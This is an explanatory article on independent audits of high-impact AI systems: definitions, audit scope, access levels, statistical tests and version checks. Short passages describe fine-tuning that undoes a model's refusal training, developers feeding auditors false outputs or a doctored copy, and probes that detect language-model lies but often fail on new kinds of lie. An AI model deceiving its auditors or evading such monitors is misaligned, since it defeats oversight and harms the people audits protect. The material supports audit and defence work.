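# Independent audits of high-impact AI systems

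## What an independent AI audit is

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria such as a maximum error rate. It ends in a reported finding. The audit is independent when the auditors neither built the system nor depend on the result. Independent audits matter most where software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare payment, medical care or bail, because the people affected can seldom see how the decision was made.

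A company under a financial audit has to give its records to the auditor. AI auditors mostly work without such records, so they give a system inputs, record the outputs and infer the rest, as Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026). The word "audit" also has no fixed legal meaning. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that in a law it may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

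*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an audit: an independent assessor, a named target, articulated expectations for that target, and the aim of holding someone to account. These conditions exclude a good deal of respectable research. Training a toy model and measuring its fairness involves no real-world target, and studying fairness in the abstract doesn't call anyone's conduct into question.

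### Origins

By the 1960s, social scientists were running audit studies to check whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. In these studies, researchers send out applicants who differ in only one trait, such as race, and compare the responses they get. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a version that used invented résumés with white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The design carried over readily to software because it doesn't require knowing how the employers made their decisions.

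Two investigations then made algorithm audits widely known. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a score that Northpointe sold to the US justice system to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, treats the investigation as a model of outside scrutiny. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which found that systems that classify faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

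New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union has since required outside checks of very large online platforms and some AI systems. Auditing, which outsiders once did uninvited, is now partly a service that companies buy to comply with the law.

### How an audit differs from other checks

People often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) argues that this confusion does practical harm, because an organisation that has not decided what a check is for will tend to pick the wrong method.

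A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An auditor may run one, but also has to specify what score is high enough and give a reason to think the tasks resemble the system's real use, since a system that scores well in a laboratory may not do as well in a welfare office.

An impact assessment describes how a system could affect people, and which people. The organisation that wants to use the system usually writes the assessment before launch, so much of it is forecast. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, treats it as a separate duty from testing. Its 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires agencies to test important systems before deployment and also to document each system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights.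 According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some writers call a study of the effects after launch an algorithmic impact evaluation. An auditor can check the claims in either document.

Red teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail or misbehave. Bogen distinguishes two uses of it. Searching for unforeseen harms requires a wide mix of testers who are free to choose what they try, while testing a particular safeguard requires specialists and a precise definition of failure. Only the safeguard test comes close to an audit, because it checks the system against something it is supposed to withstand. A list of surprising failures is valuable, but by itself it does not show whether the system met a standard.

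Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. It often rests on an audit, but requires more than a single audit does. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) listed standards for the system's performance, certification, what an auditor should measure and report, and the competence of the people doing the checking. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, though about two thirds of all the studies were proposals or concepts rather than completed audits.

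A regulator's inspector checks compliance with the law and acts with public authority. A private auditor may run the same tests on the same system, but cannot fine the company or force it to open its files unless a law or contract provides for that.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system's properties, and "assessment" for any activity that involves either. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party that gives others assurance.

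### First-, second- and third-party audits

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. Its staff can see everything and are well placed to get faults fixed, but the public rarely learns what they found. One exception came to light in 2018, when it became known that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a contractor or customer with a stake in the matter. Only a third-party audit is fully independent, because the auditor is an outsider who is independent of both the auditee (the organisation under audit) and its customers. ProPublica's audit of Northpointe is an example.

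People use these labels inconsistently. The researchers Wilson and Mislove audited the candidate-screening software of a company called pymetrics while working as its contractors. When pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many members of the research community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees had co-authored it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classes the work as second-party. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even one from an outside firm. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) counts separate organisations paid by the auditee as third parties and notes that most third-party algorithmic audits today are of this kind. Readers who see the phrase "third-party audit" therefore still need to find out who appointed the auditor and who paid.

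### Auditing behaviour and auditing procedures

An auditor can examine what a system does or how an organisation runs it. Tests of behaviour compare inputs with outputs and look for patterns of error or bias. Reviews of procedures use documents, interviews and records to establish "who knew what, where, and when" (Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). Two audits in the hiring industry emphasised different approaches. Wilson and Mislove read the pymetrics code and ran it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a rival of pymetrics, by assessing documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

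Testing a tool's results and reviewing a company's procedures can each miss problems that the other would reveal. An auditor who finds that a hiring tool rejects more women than men does not yet know whether the cause is the training data, the model or a cut-off that a recruiter chose. If the auditor reviews only procedures, all the paperwork may be in order even though the tool rejects good candidates.

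Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole, and they note that a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. That reasoning suits the developers they write about. For a tool that screens job applicants or benefit claims, the outputs are probably the higher priority, because they are what reach the applicant, and an organisation's good procedures matter mainly for their effect on those outputs.

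### Which systems count as high-impact

Governments ask for more scrutiny of some AI systems than of others. OMB treats a use of AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) quotes the full definition for federal personnel offices. The definition covers effects on civil rights, liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

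Other jurisdictions have drawn up similar lists. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act defines high-impact AI as AI that could significantly affect "human life, safety, or fundamental rights" in certain areas. The Korean news outlet Bizhankook counts ten such areas, including health care, criminal investigation, employment, loan screening, public services and education. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "high-risk", and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes law enforcement, social welfare, health care, hiring and school admissions among its examples.

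The American phrase "principal basis" is difficult for auditors to apply because a human signature at the end of the process does not settle whether a use is high-impact. Kupor, who directs the US Office of Personnel Management, asks what actually justified the decision. If software summarises each applicant's papers and an official then reads the papers and decides from them, Kupor would generally not call the use high-impact. If the official approves the summaries without opening the files, the use is high-impact, whatever the written procedure requires. The classification can therefore depend on an office's habits as much as on the software, and testing the software alone will not reveal those habits. Agencies also make the determination themselves, under a memorandum that urges them to adopt AI, so an outsider has reason to examine the exemptions with some care.

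### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps: setting the scope, getting access to the system, testing it, reporting the findings and putting them to use. A recent study by Metaxa's group, which tested chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on US abortion law, is a simple example.

Setting the scope means deciding which system to examine, whom it might harm, and what standard it has to meet. The standard can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Metaxa's group tested whether chatbots state the law correctly. Its standard was a hand-built dataset of the rules in every state, organized by procedure, week of pregnancy and type of exception.

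The auditor then needs access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, which was enough for the abortion study because anyone can question a chatbot. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as raw scores, and white-box access opens the model's full internals. Verma and colleagues stress that much depends on what the organisation did beforehand. If nobody kept logs or documented the data, the auditor may have little to inspect.

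The tests come next, and for a high-impact system they answer four questions.

- Does the system treat groups differently? ProPublica put this question to COMPAS.
- Does it work where people use it? Average accuracy in the abortion study was around 78% across the 50 states, but it was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota, and it was generally lower where the law was more restrictive. A single national figure would have hidden the failure from the people most exposed to it.
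- Can someone attack or misuse it? An applicant might plant text in a résumé to raise a score, or an intruder might extract private records.
- Do its explanations tell the truth? A faithful explanation names the factors that in fact produced the output. If a hiring tool writes a plausible rationale that had no part in its ranking, the official who relies on that rationale is checking the wrong thing.

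These tests are not routine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

The audit report sets out the scope, the finding and the reasoning, and should also state the conditions under which the finding holds. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor took on. For example, a hiring tool that passes a bias audit may still be poor at picking good employees if nobody asked the auditor to test that.

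The last step is using the findings, which is mostly up to people other than the auditors. An audit produces information, but a developer has to retrain the model, a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has to withdraw it, or a court or regulator has to step in. Metaxa recounts one of the earliest known cases, which involved SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines had developed for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of its search results and collected data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president did not dispute the bias and replied, in effect, that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. The practice ended because the Board banned it. But Birhane and colleagues, who gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work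 of journalists, regulators, law firms and others, concluded that only a subset of audits led to the accountability that the auditors wanted.

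## Setting the scope of an audit

### What counts as the system

An auditor first has to decide what to count as the system. If an employer uses a language model to screen job applications, the narrowest audit covers only the model. The auditor gives it résumés and records its output. A wider audit covers the tool, which is the model plus the employer's instructions, the settings and the cut-off score below which applicants are rejected. The widest audit covers the whole decision process, including the recruiters who read the tool's output and decide whom to call. A wider audit is more expensive and requires more people to cooperate.

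The boundary matters because the same model can behave differently from one tool to another. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, controlling which qualifications each résumé contained. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100, and 59.5 once the researchers had removed three required qualifications. But when they asked the same model only to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time. When shown pairs of résumés, all four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second, so the order in which the surrounding software presents applicants can affect who gets chosen.

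Roy and colleagues worked out which cut-off score best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions. This score was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that replaces one model with another and keeps its old cut-off may therefore change its hiring standard without noticing.

Changing a tool's cut-off score can also turn a pass into a fail, even if the model stays the same. Bias audits in hiring often use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. At a cut-off of 60, the tool selects 80 men and 72 women, for a ratio of 0.9. At a cut-off of 80, it selects 30 men and 18 women, and the ratio falls to 0.6. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick,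 Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 published bias audits, found cases where an auditor had run the same tool and data at several cut-offs. The groups' selection rates changed in some of these cases but not in others.

The result can also depend on the employer. Suppose a vendor sells one tool to two firms. The large firm has 450 male and 450 female applicants, and the tool selects half of each. The small firm has 50 of each, and the tool selects 25 men and 10 women, for an impact ratio of 0.4. Across both firms, the tool selects 250 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women. An auditor who looked only at the combined ratio of 0.94 would miss the disparity at the small firm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed recommendations by the pymetrics software and found impact ratios above 0.8 for every racial group in the combined data. It still argues for analysing each position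 separately, because the software influences hiring at many employers and for many kinds of job.

How recruiters use a score can matter as much as the score itself. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, give the example of a tool that displays candidates over several pages. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, a candidate on page four is unlikely to be contacted, even with a respectable score. The auditor then has reason to check how often candidates from each group appear on the first page.

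The law may not settle an audit's scope. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's rules on bias audits leave open whether the audit covers only the hiring tool or the whole hiring process. A sensible rule is that an audit should cover everything the claim being audited covers. A vendor can answer for its tool at stated settings, but an employer that says its hiring is fair has to let the auditor examine what its recruiters do.

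### How auditors examine whole systems

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* covers 58 documents, chosen from 4,259 because they treated integration as central to the audit. Integration means how a system's parts work together and with their surroundings. It can fail inside one system, as when a transfer of patient records introduces formatting errors that affect a diagnosis. It can fail between a system and its users, for example when physicians use a tool's recommendations to help decide which patients to see first. It can also fail between AI systems, for example if a language model summarises patient records badly for a separate model that predicts risk.

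Of the 58 documents, 38 only propose an approach. The review reports that most audits lacked an external, independent auditor, but gives no exact count. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and more than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. The review suggests that access may explain this, since insiders have the data and the model's parameters and outsiders usually do not. It drew mainly on academic databases, searched in late 2024, so it may under-represent audits by companies and community groups.

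### From a claim to a pass mark

After drawing the boundary, the auditor has to restate the claim so that evidence could refute it. "The tool ranks applicants fairly" is too vague to test because it leaves the applicants, the jobs and the meaning of fairness unspecified. For a tool with a cut-off, the auditor might take the following steps.

1. The auditor makes the claim specific: at the cut-off of 70 that this employer uses for warehouse jobs, the tool does not put women or men at a disadvantage.
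2. The criterion attaches a measure to the claim. Here, the impact ratio must be at least 0.8.
3. The evidence is whatever the measure needs, such as each applicant's score and sex, the version of the tool and the settings in force.
4. The sample is everyone who applied in the past twelve months, with a rule for applicants who did not state their sex.
5. The pass mark covers uncertainty too, including whether a ratio of 0.82 from a small sample is good enough.

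The auditor should write down the full scope before testing, because someone who has already seen the results can pick the period, group or measure that gives the preferred answer. Recording the scope first also shows what a test could have found. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which proposes an audit method for AI assistants built into operating systems, warns that a clean result can give false assurance if the auditor has not first established which data and functions the assistant could reach.

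An audit's verdict can depend on the criterion it uses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of the dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, in which both sides relied on the same underlying data. ProPublica judged the score by its false alarms. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with a similar chance of reoffending in each group.

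### Evidence and the burden of proof

The computer scientists Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write f for the system and g for the requirement, and the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the four-fifths rule, g(f) can be 0.8 minus the impact ratio. A system with a ratio of 0.9 then complies, because g(f) is −0.1, and one with a ratio of 0.6 does not, because g(f) is 0.2.

The auditor sees only a sample, so the true value of g(f) remains uncertain. The auditor therefore needs a decision rule that turns evidence into a verdict, and a tolerance, which is how often the rule may mistakenly find a compliant system noncompliant. The auditor also needs a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as the makeup of the applicant pool.

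An audit also needs a starting presumption of either compliance or non-compliance. Suppose the sample has 50 men and 50 women, and the tool selects 25 men and 18 women. The ratio of selection rates is 0.72, but with so few people the true ratio could easily be above the 0.8 threshold. The tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

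Cen and Alur compare the choice between presuming compliance and presuming non-compliance to the burden of proof in law, and argue that it affects how companies behave. Under a presumption of compliance, a company has no incentive to hand over more data, because a shortage of evidence works in its favour. Under the opposite presumption, the company has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. New York's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption applies. This omission is a defect, because a test can produce significant evidence against a presumption but cannot confirm one. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

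The scope also determines what access the auditor needs. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should at least be able to test the finished model on inputs they choose, because models with the same training data or the same design can behave differently. This access may be enough to estimate an impact ratio if the auditor also knows the characteristics of the real applicants. It will not show what the developers intended, so a claim about intent needs other evidence.

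### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues, who work for the auditing company BABL AI, describe a procedure called the criterion audit, in which an independent external auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard. Someone first has to break those requirements down into criteria that the auditor can check against evidence. The criteria have to be public, and so do the results, at least in a restricted form. Auditors need standardised training and accreditation.

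The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the documents are accurate, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report on whether the system met each criterion, and the system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

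Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria for New York's law. The criteria cover the bias analysis, the people accountable for bias, and the company's own assessment of the risks. Several deal directly with scope. The company has to define the tool, justify any cut-off, list every setting a user can change, and identify those that affect who gets selected. It must also disclose which settings it used for the analysis, so an employer with different settings can see that the figures may not apply to its own use.

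In this version of the audit, the company runs the bias tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves might not judge them impartially, though they accept that direct testing may better prevent auditors from approving tools without proper scrutiny. If an impact ratio falls below 0.8, the criteria require the company to explain the disadvantage, but the tool does not automatically fail. A tool could therefore meet every criterion and pass while still selecting one group far less often than another. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells these audits and would benefit if more companies adopted them.

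### How scope goes wrong

An auditee that controls the scope can choose one that it expects to pass. An easy way to do this is to choose which dates the audit covers. If a tool performed badly in the spring, the auditee can start the data in the summer. According to Cen and Alur, New York's rules allow a bias audit to leave out particular periods as long as the published summary discloses the choice. Disclosure only helps if somebody asks what happened in the missing months, so the auditor should set the dates in advance and require a reason for any gap.

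Pooling data from several employers can be legitimate, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable test. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reprints the US regulation that contains the rule. When an employer's figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to rely on, the regulation allows evidence from elsewhere if the procedure was "used in the same manner in similar circumstances". Employers that set different cut-offs do not obviously meet that condition. Readers also need to know whose data an audit uses, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's published audit came from that employer.

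Another mistake is to test a component and report on the whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* criticises a study that claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model, using figures such as sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches). Those figures do not show what a doctor does with the result. A narrow audit can still be useful if the auditor is open about its limits. Wilson and colleagues audited only one pymetrics product because they could not get access to the company's other tools, and they stated what they had left out.

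### When an audit expires

An audit's findings apply to the version that the auditor tested. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tying the approved version and configuration to each deployment, with a record of when and where it went live and who could change it. Without such a record, nobody can be sure that the tool in use is the one that passed. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 with their successors from 2024, they found it hard to tell whether a change in the results reflected a change in the tool, because the reports did not give version numbers.

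Some laws limit how old an audit can be. New York, for example, prohibits employers from using a hiring tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. But the tool may change the day after the audit, and a new audit may rest on old data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period as the previous ones. Other laws tie audits to events, as the European Union's AI Act does by requiring a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. This avoids the problem with time limits but requires a definition of "substantial", and the Act leaves it unclear how much a company can change another developer's model before it takes on legal duties of its own.

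Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, periodically, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and add reviews after a new release or serious incident. Vadlamani and colleagues also favour continuous monitoring, because the people using a system and the data reaching it can change even when the software does not. An audit of a hiring tool could briefly state that its findings apply to a particular model, set of instructions, cut-off and kind of job. The résumé experiments give an employer good reason to test again after changing any of these.

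### Whether the criteria are mature enough

Some organisations object that AI criteria are too immature to support required audits. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, records several such submissions. One opposed any requirement for third-party audits in employment, arguing that there were not yet accepted standards for evaluating bias. Another estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The review of whole-system audits partly supports the objection about immature criteria. Its 58 documents assess 33 qualities and contain more than 28 approaches, so two auditors could examine the same tool and test different things.

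The reply is that criteria improve with use. NTIA argues that requirements give organisations a reason to build stronger evaluation systems, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help update standards based on real outcomes. The COMPAS dispute is a modest example, because each side had named its measure and outsiders could see what the disagreement was about.

This reply is persuasive only if auditors publish their criteria and someone revises them. A crude criterion can remain in use for years once it is written into law, and Lam and colleagues criticize New York's law for making companies disclose impact ratios without requiring them to address the bias. The objection is also stronger in some fields than in others. Hiring auditors can at least start from the four-fifths rule, but Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety still assumes people will know unsafe behaviour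 when they see it. Without a similar starting point, an auditor can report measurements but has little basis for announcing a pass.

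## Getting access to the system

An auditor who has settled the scope knows what evidence the audit needs. Most of that evidence belongs to the auditee, which has reasons to withhold some of it. The two sides therefore usually negotiate what the auditor may see, for how long, and on what terms.

### Levels of access

Auditors classify access to a model by how much of its inner workings they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category for the material around the model, called outside-the-box access.

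| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | Whether the tool selects men and women at different rates, or changes its answer when only the name changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as raw scores | How close rejected applicants came to the cut-off |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes for each input) | Whether the model works out an applicant's sex from other details, and which small edits to a résumé would flip a decision |
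| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs and staff | Where a bias came from, and what the company knew about it |

Auditors can learn different things from different outside-the-box materials. Training data may show that a tool learned from years of lopsided hiring. Logs record how the tool treated real applicants, whom test inputs can only imitate. Documents can reveal why the developer chose one design over another. The company's own test results let the auditor concentrate on what nobody has checked. Staff can explain how they assembled a dataset and what they left out.

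An auditor also needs time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Yet the outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Auditors need computing power too, because one who can run only a few hundred queries will miss rare failures.

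Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three packages for the most advanced models, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest the most extensive package for models whose abilities have increased sharply, or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. An auditor of a welfare or hiring tool might reasonably want complete logs but little or no access to the model's internals.

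### The case against black-box audits

In 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models consisted mostly of sending inputs and reading outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor must guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs in those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

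Casper and colleagues' most important point is that an auditor can show a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can show a fault is absent without further assumptions. Their example is a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for slanted replies. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations which users said they were conservative and which said they were liberal. If it can't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander in this way.

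White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo that training, so auditors can find out what the model can still do.

Cen and Alur reached a more moderate conclusion. They treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit, but argue that full access to how a developer built a system is often unnecessary. A black-box test still works after the developer redesigns the model, and it takes few enough resources to repeat. Cen and Alur agree that some audits need more access, so the dispute is about how much the extra access is worth for a given question, which neither paper measured.

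### Measuring what access is worth

Cen later returned to the question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers simulated audits using a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained each probe on cases where they knew the right answer and tested it on cases it had not seen. They varied three resources together: access to the audited model's internals, the amount of data (the number of queries or transcripts), and computing power (the size of the probe). They ran every combination 64 times, on three audit tasks.

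The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, defined as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A bigger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

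This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a property of a system's outputs and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. An auditor in the field would probably skip the probe and compare selection rates directly, but would face the same difficulty. With 50 men, 50 women and selection rates near one half, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Reducing that to one point requires 5,000 men and 5,000 women.

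The second task was to catch a developer who reports false outputs. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns either the model's real response or its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and measured success by AUROC, a score for how well a test separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at 0.50 however much data and computing power it was given, because a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to.

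The improvement here came from access. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score added 0.08. A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers, and the hidden layers are those between input and output. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one closest to the input 0.05. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.7, so even an auditor with all of this access would often be wrong.

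The third task for the probes was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers used four existing models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which the models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text alone.

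These lie detectors did badly on new kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, their average score was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than about chance. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the original lies. Regulators should be wary of a lie detector that has been shown to work only on lies its developers commissioned.

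The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were small networks that took five made-up input features, far simpler than a real credit or hiring model. The language models were realistic, but the researchers tested them on benchmark transcripts and with only one kind of audit. A better-designed probe might also do more with the same resources. The experiment left out training data, documents, logs and fine-tuning, so it doesn't test much of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

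Even so, the results suggest that their title is right about some audits and wrong about others. An auditor who wants to measure a gap in selection rates should first negotiate for more data about real applicants. Access to internals is worth negotiating for if the auditee could be doctoring the outputs, or if the claim is about something hidden in the model. Goyal and colleagues propose that rules for audits specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, which would also give the two sides something to trade.

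### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Good access is of little use if auditors test the wrong version of a system. This can happen unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation before release, so that the public gets a different version from the one evaluators tested. A company could also deliberately prepare a well-behaved copy for the auditor.

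The auditor can start with the auditee's records of which version and settings were live on each date. If the auditee holds the model as a file, the auditor can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the file on the live server. An auditee that rents its model from another company may not have the file. In that case it can supply only the version name that the supplier reports, which is weaker evidence.

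Records show what the company wrote down, so the auditor should also compare outputs. One method is to replay past decisions.

1. The auditor picks applications at random from the complete log of live decisions.
2. The auditor runs the same applications through the test copy, with the settings that the log gives for that date.
3. The auditor compares the new results with the recorded ones and asks the company to explain every mismatch.

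If the live version and the test copy disagree on 1% of applications, the chance that 300 random replays all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 matches out of 300 are good evidence that the two disagree on no more than about 1% of applications. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an auditor testing one has to repeat each input several times and compare the spread of results.

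Replaying decisions fails if the company has edited the log. To avoid this problem, the auditor can submit test applications through the public website, without warning, and compare the results with those from the audit copy. This also gives the auditor a second set of outputs that did not pass through the people handling the audit, which offers a way to avoid the poor results in the false-outputs experiment. The method only works after launch, and the auditor may need permission in the contract to submit applications from invented people.

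### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have two serious reasons for restricting access. First, a leak could help competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor who sees the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out the model's size and design, and that someone who evaluates several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. The second reason is privacy. An auditor of a benefits tool may need data on people's incomes, illnesses and ethnicity. Cen and Alur point out that even EU regulators have to limit their handling of such data to what is necessary and proportionate.

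But withholding a model's internals from auditors doesn't remove the danger of leaks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary black-box access to extract training data and copy models' abilities. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival AI developers regularly try to recruit them.

A company can reduce the risk by letting auditors run their analyses on its own servers, where they can study the model's internals without copying its weights. Alternatively, auditors can write tests using a mock model and mock data, which the company then runs on the real ones. This works well for personal records if the company shares only group totals. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet built an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

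A secure room gives the auditor more freedom. The auditor works at the company's premises, on its machines, and takes out only what the two sides have agreed on. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, which shows that on-site inspection can work for very sensitive technology. More ordinary safeguards include temporary accounts, logs of which files the auditor opened, and non-disclosure agreements.

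Confidentiality terms that protect a company's secrets can also suppress an auditor's findings. A good contract would let the company remove specific technical details but not the auditor's conclusions, and would require the auditor to note in the report that something was removed. The evaluation organisation METR used a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, along with non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one.

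### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the leading AI companies began to call for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company, ideally with the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late for harm that arises while the company is still developing the model or using it internally, and reveals little about the company's monitoring. Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

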